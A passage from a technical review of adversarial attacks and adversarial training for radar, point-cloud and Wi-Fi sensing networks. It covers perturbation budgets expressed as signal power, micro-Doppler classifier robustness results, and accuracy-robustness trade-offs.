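Point clouds need other measures because an attacker can add or remove points. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) defines the budget generally, as a limit ε on some measure of distance between the original and altered clouds. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) distinguishes between attacks that add points, remove them or shift them, and limits the number removed. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) limits both the number of added points and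 the size of the perturbation.

Such counts are hard to apply to radar. In *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (2020), moving 1, 10 or 150 points was enough to make networks label a monitor as a chair or a table. A pedestrian may produce only five radar points, so a limit of ten removed points would allow all of them to be deleted. A limit on the share of points removed from each object would be more informative.

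A single limit in metres on how far points can be shifted also suits radar badly. With a range resolution of 15 cm and an angular resolution of 10 degrees, neighbouring cells at 50 m are 15 cm apart in distance but almost 9 m apart sideways. Separate limits on distance, angle and velocity would match what the radar measures.

### What ε = 0.1 costs in signal power

Suppose a range-Doppler map is in decibels, with a 60 dB range scaled to values from 0 to 1. A per-cell limit of ε = 0.1 then allows a change of 6 dB, enough to double a cell's amplitude because 10^(6/20) ≈ 2.

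Doubling a cell's amplitude from A to 2A takes an added signal of amplitude A if it arrives in phase with the signal already there. If the two signals are 90 degrees out of phase, the added signal needs an amplitude of 1.73A, which is 4.8 dB more power. Halving the cell's amplitude, a 6 dB reduction, takes an added signal of only 0.5A, but it must arrive with exactly the opposite phase.

The power needed depends on the cell. The table compares a noise cell with a target cell 40 dB above it, taking the noise amplitude as 1:

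| | Noise cell | Target cell |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude before | 1 | 100 |
| Amplitude after a 6 dB rise | 2 | 200 |
| Amplitude of the added in-phase signal | 1 | 100 |
| Power of the added signal | 1 | 10,000 |
| Typical random variation due to receiver noise | 5.6 dB | 0.06 dB |

Both cells change by the same ε, but the added power is 10,000 times (40 dB) greater in the target cell. If 20 of a map's 32,768 cells contain such targets, raising every cell by 6 dB would put about 86% of the added power into those 20 cells.

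The last row of the table gives the standard deviation that receiver noise alone would cause. A 6 dB change is ordinary in a noise cell, but in the target cell it is about 100 times the typical effect of noise. A budget meant to represent receiver noise should therefore allow much smaller decibel changes in strong cells than in weak ones. The echo from a real target also varies as the target turns, and covering that variation requires measurements of it.

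The decibel range matters as much as ε. With a 40 dB range, ε = 0.1 allows a 4 dB change, which an in-phase signal of amplitude 0.58A can produce. With an 80 dB range, it allows an 8 dB change, which takes 1.5A. An engineer may choose the range only to make the image clear, but going from 40 dB to 80 dB raises the permitted signal power by about 8 dB.

On a linear amplitude scale with the strongest cell at 1, the same ε allows an added amplitude of up to 0.1 in every cell. A perturbation at this limit has the same power in every cell, 20 dB below that of the strongest cell.

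### Two studies with a budget of 0.1

Both micro-Doppler studies set ε to 0.1, but neither paper describes the input scale well enough to convert this to decibels. Czerkawski and colleagues apply the limit to the real and imaginary parts but do not give their scale. If each part has an average power of 1, the largest allowed perturbation is 20 dB weaker than the average signal. If the strongest cell has an amplitude of 1 and the average power is 30 dB below it, the largest allowed perturbation is 13 dB stronger than the average signal. They describe the features that the attack exploits as having very low power, but a reader cannot check this without the scale.

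Zhou and colleagues (2023) use steps of 0.01 and 20 iterations. They normalise the inputs by the mean and standard deviation of the training set, which suggests that a perturbation of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. For a decibel spectrogram with a standard deviation of 10 dB, that would be 1 dB.

However, the paper's description of the attack also constrains x + δ to between 0 and 1, and calls this constraint typical for normalised data. Some values normalised by mean and standard deviation are negative, so the two descriptions are inconsistent. If the 0 to 1 input range instead covered 60 dB, the budget would be 6 dB. The paper gives no decibel range, so 1 dB and 6 dB are both only illustrations.

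The same paper does set its noise corruptions in decibels, adding white noise at average signal-to-noise ratios from 5 to 15 dB. The noise level is calculated for an assumed input power of 0 dBW (1 watt), so if a spectrogram's numerical power is 10 dB lower, the actual ratios are also 10 dB lower. Researchers therefore need to measure the signal's power for a decibel figure to be useful.

For another of its corruptions, the paper uses CFAR to separate signal cells from noise cells in the spectrogram, then compares the average power of the two groups. Researchers could describe an adversarial budget similarly, by reporting the perturbation's strength relative to the cells that contain the person and relative to the background.

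### A signal below the noise can form a clear peak

The Fourier transforms raise a steady signal further above the noise when there are more samples. The 77 GHz dataset that Zhou and colleagues use has 256 samples per chirp and 128 chirps per frame, or N = 32,768 samples per frame.

Suppose that an added signal has amplitude a in every sample and that the noise has average power σ². In the cell that matches the signal's range and velocity, the two transforms turn all N contributions to the same phase and add them. The signal's amplitude becomes Na and its power N²a². The noise contributions have random phases, so their powers add and give Nσ². The signal-to-noise ratio changes as follows:

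before: a² / σ²
after: N²a² / (Nσ²) = N · a² / σ²

The gain is 10 log₁₀ 32,768 ≈ 45 dB, with 24 dB from the range transform and 21 dB from the Doppler transform. Practical processors lose a few decibels of this because they taper the samples to suppress false side peaks.

A signal 30 dB below the noise has about 3% of the noise amplitude in each sample, too little to notice in a plot of the samples. In an ideal map, the signal appears 15 dB above the noise, enough to pass a CFAR factor of 10 dB. Rounding in the converter does not remove the signal if the receiver noise spans at least about one rounding step, because the noise then randomises the rounding errors.

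*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which studies attacks on networks that classify one-dimensional radar signals, limits the change to each value so that it stays within the quantisation noise and natural clutter. It also cites the limited range of the transmitter's converter and the risk of triggering an alarm in the receiver. These are better reasons for limiting a radar perturbation than whether a person could see it. But the limit applies to each sample separately, so if the receiver computed a range-Doppler map, a steady signal within the limit could still produce a clear peak.

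The gain also explains why the same L∞ limit allows different perturbations when applied to the samples than when applied to the map. If the Fourier transforms are scaled to preserve energy and no tapering is used, a steady signal of amplitude ε in every sample becomes a single peak of amplitude √N · ε, or 181ε, in the map. A pulse of amplitude 181ε in one sample spreads over the whole map, with amplitude ε in every cell. A limit of ε per cell therefore permits a single-sample pulse 181 times as large as a limit of ε per sample does.

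These transforms preserve energy, so a signal-to-perturbation ratio computed over the whole frame is the same for the samples and the complex map. Taking the magnitude or logarithm breaks this equality.

### Most freely drawn spectrogram changes match no signal

A range-Doppler transform is reversible if it is untapered and produces as many complex cells as there are samples. Any change to the complex map then corresponds to some change in the samples, though an attacker may be unable to make that change. With a spectrogram that uses overlapping windows, some changes to the spectrogram don't correspond to any change in the samples.

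Czerkawski and colleagues use overlapping 64-sample windows, and each step adds 16 new samples but produces 64 spectrogram values. Ignoring the ends of the recording, the spectrogram therefore has four times as many values as the signal has samples, and the extra values cannot vary independently.

If G is the matrix that turns a signal s into its spectrogram, a perturbation matches a real signal only if δ = Gs for some s. These perturbations occupy a quarter of the dimensions of the full space. A freely drawn δ almost never lies among them, just as a point placed at random in a room almost never lies exactly on a given line. The closest perturbation that does match a signal is

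δ' = G (GᴴG)⁻¹ Gᴴ δ

where Gᴴ is the conjugate transpose of G. For random changes of equal average size in every direction, δ' keeps a quarter of the energy, a loss of 6 dB. Adversarial changes are not random, so they may lose more or less.

The factor of four applies before Czerkawski and colleagues resize the spectrogram to 128 by 128. They use 128 velocity bins and reduce the number of columns. If they get the extra bins by padding each 64-sample window with zeros, each column still has only 64 independent complex values. Perturbations that match a signal then occupy at most half of the dimensions of the resized input, but the PGD attack can change every dimension independently.

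An inner loop can apply this projection after each step, but the projection may push some cells above ε, so the code has to check the limit again. Perturbing the signal itself makes the projection unnecessary. If the network reads only magnitudes, the possible inputs no longer form a linear subspace, and the simple projection formula does not apply.

### Limits on the map, the samples and the transmitter

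A perturbation limit set on the radar signal can cover properties that a per-cell limit leaves out. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (Guesmi and Alouani, 2022) attacks a network that distinguishes cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams. The ultra-wideband radar sends pulses a few nanoseconds long instead of FMCW chirps, and the network takes the echo as a one-dimensional input signal.

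PGD caused errors in 50% of cases at ε = 0.001 and in 98% at ε = 0.01 when the noise was tailored to each recording and perfectly aligned with it. FGSM, a single-step attack, caused errors in 64% of cases at ε = 0.001. A well-tuned PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack, so the 50% figure probably understates how vulnerable the network is.

A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for all recordings, needed about ten times the amplitude of a tailored one, or 20 dB more power, for a similar effect. The PGD-based universal version reached 92% at ε = 0.05, while tailored PGD reached 96% at ε = 0.005. Even a slight delay between noise and echo greatly weakened these attacks, and the weakest perturbations then had no effect. Guesmi and Alouani therefore optimised their noise over many delays, and limited its frequency band and duration as well as its amplitude.

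The budget can also limit transmitted power. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, express it as the ratio of attack power to sensing-signal power. They study scanners such as those used for airport screening, which form detailed images at distances well under a metre. They measured radar waveforms, then simulated a fully informed and synchronised attacker against ten imaging algorithms.

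The ratio of attack power to sensing power can be used to compare algorithms whose images have different scales. Without a power limit, hiding a target took an average ratio of 0.23 for five classical algorithms and 4.6 for five learned ones. With the ratio fixed at 0.1, or 10 dB below the sensing power, the attack still worked on most of the classical algorithms, while images from the learned ones stayed closer to the true scene.

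Converting a power limit into a change on a car radar's map requires knowing the distances to the interfering transmitter and the target. In the earlier example of mutual interference, a radar of equal power and a 10 m² target were both 100 m away, and the radar's signal arrived 41 dB stronger than the target's echo. If both are 10 m away, the difference is only 21 dB.

Raising the target's cell by 6 dB requires an added signal that is about as strong as the echo, falls in the same cell and is in phase with the echo. Transmitting that signal takes about 1/12,600 of the radar's own power at 100 m and about 1/126 at 10 m. A perturbation budget that looks large on the map can therefore require little transmit power.

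| Budget applies to | Typical form | What it describes directly | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map or spectrogram | ε per value | The change at the network's input | Input scale, and a check that some signal could cause the change |
| Sampled signal | ε per sample, or a ratio in dB | The change that the receiver records | Processing gain, timing and frequency band |
| Transmitted power | Ratio to the radar's own power | The strength of the attacker's equipment | Distances, antenna gains, timing and processing gain |

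### How far physical constraints weaken an attack on Wi-Fi sensing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured how much an attack on Wi-Fi sensing weakens when its perturbations must resemble a radio signal. Their receiver measures how a room and the people in it alter a communication signal on many narrow frequency channels. The system transmits no chirps and produces no range-Doppler map, so their percentages do not apply to FMCW radar.

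The study tested five network architectures at ratios of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB. In white-box attacks on activity recognition, the average success rate rose from 3.0% at 40 dB to 64.8% at 5 dB on the laboratory dataset NTU-Fi, and from 13.2% to 69.4% on CSI-Bench, which was recorded in ordinary surroundings. Reporting results for several budgets, rather than a single ε, shows where a network begins to fail.

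The constraints first spread each perturbation over neighbouring frequency channels, because reflections in a room affect nearby frequencies in similar ways. They also smooth it over time, because movement changes the signal gradually, and impose the correlations found between the receiving antennas. Finally, they scale the perturbation down if it exceeds the energy limit.

For universal perturbations at 10 dB, these constraints had a large effect on activity recognition:

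| Dataset | Success without constraints | Success with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| NTU-Fi | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| CSI-Bench | 72.3% | 20.5% |

Although the nominal energy limit in decibels was the same with and without the constraints, the constraints cut the average success rate by about half on one dataset and by more than two thirds on the other. The results varied widely between architectures, with standard deviations of 11 to 27 percentage points.

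Part of the drop may come from a weaker search. Every constrained perturbation also satisfies the plain energy limit, so an ideal unconstrained attack would succeed at least as often as a constrained one. But in white-box attacks on person identification with CSI-Bench, adding the constraints raised average success from 2.2% to 5.4%. The unconstrained search therefore missed some successful perturbations, and the constrained search may have missed others.

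Gopalakrishnan and Hailes changed stored data and sent nothing over the air, and they have not checked their constraints against recorded attacks. They normalised the amplitudes of each frequency channel by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They applied the attack after this step, so the 10 dB figure is the size of the perturbation relative to the normalised variation in the data, not to the total received power.

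The training budget can differ from the testing budget. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained their networks against perturbations at 20 dB and tested them at 10 dB, where the perturbation has ten times the energy. Average robust accuracy for activity recognition was 36.3% on NTU-Fi and 9.0% on CSI-Bench. These figures measure how well the protection extends beyond the training budget, not how well it worked at 20 dB.

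## Micro-Doppler classifiers: gains in robustness and losses in clean accuracy

Both micro-Doppler studies with a budget of 0.1 found that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy on spectrograms, but they measured different benefits. Czerkawski and colleagues (2022) counted the recordings their networks still classified correctly under PGD attack. Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured errors under noise, dropped frames and other ordinary corruption.

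Both studies used the Glasgow recordings, which come from a 5.8 GHz radar. Its wavelength is about 5 cm, so it is not a millimetre-wave radar, and a given speed produces a Doppler shift 13 times smaller than at 77 GHz. Only Zhou and colleagues' second dataset comes from a 77 GHz radar.

### Accuracy under attack on 438 recordings

Czerkawski and colleagues trained two convolutional networks of different sizes on half of the 1,752 recordings. They used a quarter to choose the best epoch and the remaining quarter, about 438 recordings, for testing. They trained each network in four ways: on the original recordings, on PGD examples, on recordings shifted in time, and on both PGD examples and shifted recordings. The attack took 20 steps within the budget of 0.1.

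A separate test shifted each recording by up to 20 time steps and kept the worst result. One step is about 4 ms, or 8 ms in some longer recordings, so the largest shift is usually about 80 ms.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, standard | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| Larger, PGD examples | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| Larger, time shifts | 91% | 4% | 84% |
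| Larger, both | 90% | 32% | 81% |
| Smaller, standard | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| Smaller, PGD examples | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| Smaller, time shifts | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| Smaller, both | 84% | 35% | 74% |

After standard training, both networks misclassified every test recording under PGD, which searches for worst-case changes to the input. Czerkawski and colleagues had added random noise as strong as the signal to the networks' inputs to limit overfitting, but this did not protect the networks against PGD.

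Adversarial training helped, but the attack still fooled the larger network on four out of five recordings and the smaller one on three out of five. Czerkawski and colleagues kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which may explain part of this weakness. If they computed that loss on unaltered recordings, this choice favoured clean accuracy over robustness.

Training on PGD examples also reduced the larger network's accuracy on time-shifted recordings from 76% to 58%. A shift of a few milliseconds changes many spectrogram values by more than 0.1, so it lies outside the changes the network was trained to resist. Adding shifted recordings to the training data fixed this, and the larger network then outperformed its standard-trained version on all three tests, with 90% accuracy on clean data and 32% under PGD.

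Training the smaller network on shifted recordings alone, by contrast, reduced its clean accuracy from 89% to 78%, which Czerkawski and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. Its best accuracy under attack, 40%, came from training on PGD examples without shifts.

### Attacks computed on a different network

Czerkawski and colleagues also attacked each network with examples transferred from the other. Examples from the smaller network, after standard training, reduced the larger network's accuracy from 86% to 39%. Examples from the larger network reduced the smaller one's accuracy from 89% to 41%. The most damaging examples came from networks trained on time shifts and reduced accuracy to 24% and 25%.

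Training on both PGD examples and shifts protected the networks much better against transferred examples than against a direct attack. The most damaging transferred examples reduced accuracy to 69% for the larger network and 64% for the smaller one, compared with 32% and 35% when the attacker had the weights.

Czerkawski and colleagues follow the interpretation that adversarial examples exploit features of the training data, not quirks of one network, so two networks trained on the same data would share weaknesses. In their gesture study, Ozbulak and colleagues trained each architecture on two groups of people with no one in common, which lets readers separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture. They attacked range-Doppler frames instead of spectrograms and required the network to output a particular wrong gesture. The table gives success rates for their PGD-like attack.

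| Examples computed on | Same architecture, other people | Other convolutional architecture, same people | Other convolutional architecture, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 79% | 35% | 30% |
| Large convolutional network | 35% | 28% | 19% |

When the attacker had the network's weights, the attack succeeded every time. Without them, success for the small network depended much more on a shared architecture than on shared training data. A third network, which adds a recurrent layer to track changes over time, showed the opposite pattern. Examples from the same architecture trained on other people fooled it in 13% of cases, while examples from the two convolutional architectures trained on the same people fooled it in 35% and 38%. Shared data therefore explain only part of the transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues limited the computing time for each example, so an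 attacker with more time might do better.

Transfer attacks have since improved. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, argue that methods designed for photographs transfer poorly because they ignore how information is distributed in a spectrogram. Their attack considers which classes resemble one another and targets local regions of time and velocity that different networks rely on. They tested it on seven architectures, using one dataset for recognising gaits and another for identifying people from several kinds of movement. Networks gave the attacker's chosen answer about 7% and 4% more often on the two datasets, respectively, than under the strongest competing method.

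Czerkawski and colleagues used ordinary PGD for their transfer tests, so their figures of 69% and 64% are upper limits on accuracy against an attacker without the model's weights. An attack designed specifically for transfer might reduce accuracy further.

### Corruption error on indoor and aquatic activities

Zhou and colleagues tested for damage that could occur without an attacker. Their nine corruptions fall into three groups:

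- **Velocity:** stretching or compressing the velocity axis, shuffling neighbouring cells, and reducing the velocity resolution
- **Time:** speeding up or slowing down the motion, dropping frames, changing the length of the Fourier window, and blanking part of the recording
- **Intensity:** raising the background level and adding white noise

They applied each corruption at several severities. To compare networks, they divided each network's total error under a corruption by that of a baseline network, then averaged over the nine corruptions:

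CE_i = Σ_l (1 − Acc_i,l) / Σ_l (1 − Acc_base,i,l)
mCE = (CE_1 + … + CE_9) / 9

Here i is the corruption, l is its severity and mCE stands for mean corruption error. Suppose the baseline makes errors on 10%, 20% and 30% of recordings at three severities, and another network on 8%, 14% and 20%. The other network's corruption error is 42/60 = 0.70. The ratio would be the same if all the error rates were a tenth as large, so it does not measure how often the network is wrong.

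The baseline is ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image-recognition network. Besides the Glasgow recordings, Zhou and colleagues used radar data of people floating, struggling in the water, and swimming backstroke, breaststroke and freestyle.

| ResNet-18 with | Indoor clean accuracy | Indoor mCE | Aquatic clean accuracy | Aquatic mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.83% | 1.00 | 88.73% | 1.00 |
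| Adversarial training | 94.79% | 0.73 | 87.17% | 0.78 |
| Image-style augmentation | 96.88% | 0.80 | 87.50% | 0.99 |
| SpecAugment | 95.83% | 0.70 | 90.94% | 0.73 |
| All three methods | 93.75% | 0.79 | 88.44% | 0.68 |
| CVD input, standard training | 93.49% | 1.30 | 78.48% | 1.71 |

Adversarial training reduced corruption error by 27% indoors and 22% in the water, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. It reduced the error for all nine aquatic corruptions and eight of the nine indoor ones. The exception was blanking part of an indoor recording, which had a corruption error of 1.17. The largest indoor improvement was for white noise, with a corruption error of 0.37.

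This is good evidence of a wider benefit because the training used PGD perturbations and none of the nine corruptions. Zhou and colleagues also measured how far each network fell below its own clean accuracy, and the results support the same conclusion. The adversarially trained network's average drop was 0.29 times the baseline's indoors and 0.50 times the baseline's in the water.

However, the paper reports no accuracy under PGD, so it does not show whether the network resists the attack it was trained on. Its corruption errors of 0.73 and 0.78 therefore cannot be compared with the robust accuracies of 20% and 40% that Czerkawski and colleagues measured.

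Clean accuracy predicted corruption error poorly. A network combining convolutional and recurrent layers scored 94.53% indoors, with a mean corruption error of 1.06. A seven-layer convolutional network scored almost as high, at 93.49%, but its mean corruption error was 1.61. Adding attention modules, which reweight parts of the internal representation, raised ResNet-18's aquatic accuracy to 90.89%, but the modified network's corruption error rose to 1.73 when Zhou and colleagues increased the background level.

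### Augmentation borrowed from images and speech

The image-style augmentation changes brightness and contrast, crops the spectrogram and stretches it back to full size, and sometimes blurs it. In a spectrogram, brightness corresponds to signal strength and contrast roughly to the signal-to-noise ratio. Cropping and stretching is riskier because it changes the speeds in the recording and the rhythm of the person's motion, which may be what distinguishes one activity from another.

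Corruption error fell to 0.20 for indoor recordings and 0.32 for aquatic recordings when the background was raised. When the timing of the aquatic recordings was altered, the error rose to 1.75 for faster or slower motion, 1.56 for missing frames and 1.51 for a changed Fourier window.

SpecAugment comes from speech recognition and treats time and frequency separately. It makes three changes:

- **Time warping** moves a run of consecutive columns earlier or later and interpolates the rest. Some of the motion speeds up and some slows down, but the recording keeps its length.
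- **Frequency masking** blanks a band of neighbouring rows. In a micro-Doppler spectrogram, this removes a range of velocities.
- **Time masking** blanks a run of consecutive columns.

Zhou and colleagues moved columns by up to 40 time steps and blanked up to 15% of the velocities and up to half of the duration. Blanking half of the duration can remove the evidence for a label. In a ten-second recording of a fall, for example, a five-second mask may hide the whole fall while the label remains "fall".

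Even so, SpecAugment had the lowest indoor corruption error and the highest aquatic clean accuracy in the comparison. Some of its advantage comes from training on blanked recordings, since one of the nine tests also blanks part of the recording. In that test, the aquatic corruption error was 0.18. Adversarial training had no such advantage, so it may handle unfamiliar damage better than its slightly higher average error suggests.

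Combining adversarial training with both kinds of augmentation gave the lowest aquatic error, 0.68. Indoors, the combination did worse than SpecAugment or adversarial training alone and had the lowest clean accuracy of the three. Its error was above 1.2 on three of the four indoor timing corruptions, which suggests that including cropping and stretching made it weaker against them. Zhou and colleagues describe the combination as a balance between accuracy and robustness, but only the aquatic results clearly support this.

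### Two results for the cadence-velocity diagram

The studies appear to disagree about the cadence-velocity diagram (CVD), which shows how often each velocity recurs. Czerkawski and colleagues recommend it as a more reliable input. Without adversarial training, both of their networks fell to zero accuracy under PGD with spectrogram input, but with CVD input the larger network kept 58% and the smaller one 27%. Adversarial training raised these figures to 81% and 80%, with 87% clean accuracy for both. Zhou and colleagues found that the CVD increased corruption error by 30% indoors and 71% in the water.

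These results can both be correct because the tests differ. PGD makes small changes to many input values. Several of the nine corruptions alter the timing of the motion, and a CVD represents that timing. If a person walks twice as fast, their legs swing at twice the frequency, and the peaks in the diagram move accordingly.

The indoor results fit this explanation. Averaging Zhou and colleagues' corruption errors by type gives 1.74 for the four timing corruptions and 0.95 for the other five. The CVD even reduced errors to 0.49 under white noise and 0.28 under a raised background. In the water, the averages are 2.44 for timing and 1.13 for the rest, so timing remains the main problem but not the only one.

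The recordings also differ in length. A Glasgow recording contains a whole activity, while Zhou and colleagues cut the aquatic data into windows of 20 frames that often contain an incomplete movement. Each frame has 128 chirps of 0.33 ms, so 20 frames without pauses last 0.84 seconds. A Fourier transform over that time can separate rhythms only if they differ by at least about 1.2 cycles per second. Swimming strokes usually take a second or more, so a window this short cannot distinguish their rates. With ten seconds of data, the limit is 0.1 cycles per second. The loss of ten percentage points in clean accuracy on the aquatic data is therefore unsurprising.

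Scale may also partly explain the strong PGD result. An unnormalised Fourier transform over 128 columns increases the typical size of the values by a factor of √128, or about 11. If Czerkawski and colleagues applied the limit of 0.1 to the finished CVD, the perturbation would be 21 dB weaker relative to the data than with the same limit on the spectrogram. They do not specify how they scaled the transform or whether they applied PGD to the spectrogram or the CVD.

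The attack was strong enough to lower the two networks' accuracy by 30 and 58 percentage points after standard training. But the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the CVD. A fair test would change the radar samples by the same amount in both cases, then compute the spectrogram and the CVD from them. It would also help to report accuracy at increasing attack budgets until accuracy reaches zero.

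The CVD is a promising input for complete recordings of repetitive movements, and it is worth running such a test on it. The aquatic results are a strong reason not to use it for short windows from continuous motion.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a classification task in which gaining robustness unavoidably reduces clean accuracy. Each sample has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for instance 95%. There are also a large number d of weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

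A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them removes most of the random variation. With d = 16,384, the number of cells in a 128 by 128 spectrogram, the average has a standard deviation of 1/128. If η = 3/128, or 0.023, the sign of the average matches the label in 99.9% of cases, so a standard classifier will rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.047, can turn an average of η into −η. The classifier is then correct in only 0.1% of cases. The strong feature would need a change of at least 1 to be misleading, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Robustness here costs almost five percentage points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove a general limit for this task:

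robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy)

With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of the amount of training data. The example also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task will use many of the same weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features can fool them all.

Real spectrogram cells are not independent, but Czerkawski and colleagues describe their networks as relying on similar features of very low power. They also found a more visible shortcut, in which the networks associated walking with a net velocity. When they shifted a recording of someone picking up an object along the velocity axis, both networks confidently labelled it "walking". This shortcut works in the dataset but would fail for a person on a treadmill. Zhou and colleagues examined which parts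 of the input most influenced ResNet-18 and found that it often relied on the background.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes how high accuracy often depends on correlations specific to the conditions in which researchers collected the data, so training a network not to use them lowers its accuracy under those conditions. If adversarial training makes a radar network ignore one laboratory's usual background, its test accuracy there may fall while its accuracy in a new home rises. Checking this requires recordings from other rooms.

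In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that robustness does not inherently reduce clean accuracy. They found that images with different labels in real datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They attribute the observed loss to training methods that let the output change too quickly around each sample or that generalise poorly to new samples. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalisation. The disagreement is about whether real data resemble the constructed task. For spectrograms with perturbations limited to 0.1 per value, a useful first check would be whether any two recordings of different activities differ by 0.2 or less in every value.

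### A cost that comes from having too little data

Accuracy can also fall when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows this with a small linear example. Suppose the correct output equals the first of two input values, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. If neither value varies in the training data, a method that penalises large weights sets both to 0.

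Now add one training sample in which both inputs are 1 and the output, correctly, is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has moved closer to its correct value, but the second has moved away. With λ₁ and λ₂ as the variances of the two inputs in new data, the average squared error changes as follows:

before: λ₁
after: (λ₁ + λ₂) / 4

The error rises if λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. Then a correctly labelled extra sample makes the model worse, because there is too little data to determine both weights. More varied data would remove the problem.

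On CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training loses less clean accuracy as the training set grows. The same study reduced the loss with robust self-training, which trains an ordinary network, uses it to label extra images, and then trains adversarially on the original and extra images together. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the ordinary network's 95.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 58.5%.

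Training on altered inputs does not always reduce clean accuracy. In the study, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each photograph raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst such change from 0.2% to 73.9%. Time shifts raised the larger radar network's clean accuracy from 86% to 91%, possibly because a recording shifted by 80 ms still shows the same activity, just as a shifted photograph still shows the same object.

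Adversarial training does not have a consistent effect on clean accuracy when datasets are small. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it when they had many. They suggest that the benefit appears when a good classifier would have to ignore the perturbations anyway. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, clean accuracy fell most with the fewest images.

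The Glasgow results also indicate that dataset size alone does not determine how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. With the same 876 training recordings, adversarial training lowered the larger network's clean accuracy by seven percentage points on spectrograms but only one on CVDs. The smaller network lost five points on spectrograms and gained two on CVDs.

### What a few hundred test recordings can settle

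The gains under PGD are too large to be due to the choice of test recordings. An increase from 0% to 20% is about 88 of the 438 recordings, and an increase from 0% to 40% is about 175. The larger network's seven-point loss in clean accuracy is about 31 recordings. The standard error of that difference is 2.6 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the loss is also unlikely to be due to the choice of recordings.

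Smaller differences are less certain. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 40% with PGD examples alone and 35% with added time shifts, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. Czerkawski and colleagues also trained just one network for each combination of architecture and method, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random starting weights. That variation could be several points.

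The indoor loss reported by Zhou and colleagues is smaller still. All their indoor accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 384, which would make the fall from 95.83% to 94.79% a difference of four recordings (368 correct against 364). Even if the networks differed only on those four recordings, an exact test would give a 12.5% probability of a split this uneven by chance. Accuracy also fell on the aquatic data, but neighbouring windows there overlap by half, so they are not independent evidence.

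How the recordings are split also matters. Czerkawski and colleagues balanced their split of the Glasgow data, which came from 20 volunteers, by activity rather than by person, so a network may train and test on the same people. Ozbulak and colleagues kept each person's gestures in a single subset. Their two convolutional networks reached accuracies of 74% and 72%, slightly lower than in their earlier work with a random split, although they attribute the drop to having less training data.

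Reliably detecting a loss of one percentage point would take a much larger test. If two networks with the indoor accuracies above made errors independently, researchers would need about 6,500 test recordings, almost four times the whole Glasgow dataset, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

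## Range-Doppler detectors and point-cloud networks

A micro-Doppler classifier's only possible error is a wrong label, but a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so it can also miss objects, report objects that are not there or put boxes in the wrong place. Adversarial training of a detector therefore requires choosing which of these errors the inner loop should target.

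### Three losses and very few target cells

A detector's loss usually has a term for each kind of error:

L = L_presence + a · L_class + b · L_position

The presence term covers every cell of the map. It grows when the network assigns a high probability of an object to an empty cell, or a low probability to an occupied one. The class and position terms apply only to occupied cells. The developer sets the weights a and b.

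Empty cells greatly outnumber occupied ones. In a map of 32,768 cells with 20 target cells, a network that never reports anything classifies 99.94% of the cells correctly. The imbalance also distorts PGD attacks. If the probability of an object rises from 1.0% to 1.1% in every empty cell, the summed presence loss grows by about 33. If the probability falls from 50% to 10% in all 20 target cells, the loss grows by about 32. PGD therefore favours the two changes almost equally, although the first causes no visible error and the second probably hides every object. Averaging the loss separately over empty and target cells corrects this, because the first change then adds 0.001 and the second adds 1.6.

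The terms can also conflict. Suppose that raising one cell's value increases the presence loss at a rate of 3 and reduces the position loss at a rate of 5. The total falls at a rate of 2, so PGD lowers the cell instead. That moves the box further from the object but makes the object easier to detect. One remedy is to run two attacks and train on the more harmful result:

```
δ1 = PGD on the presence loss
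δ2 = PGD on the position loss
δ = whichever of the two gives the larger total loss
update the weights on x + δ
```

With 20 steps for each attack, a batch takes about 41 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of 21. Alternating between the attacks from batch to batch avoids the extra passes, but each update then covers only one kind of error.

Training a network not to miss objects may increase its false detections. A network that learns to keep reporting a car when its echo weakens may start to report cars in clutter. Evaluators therefore need separate tests for attacks that hide objects and attacks that create false ones.

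### Average precision instead of accuracy

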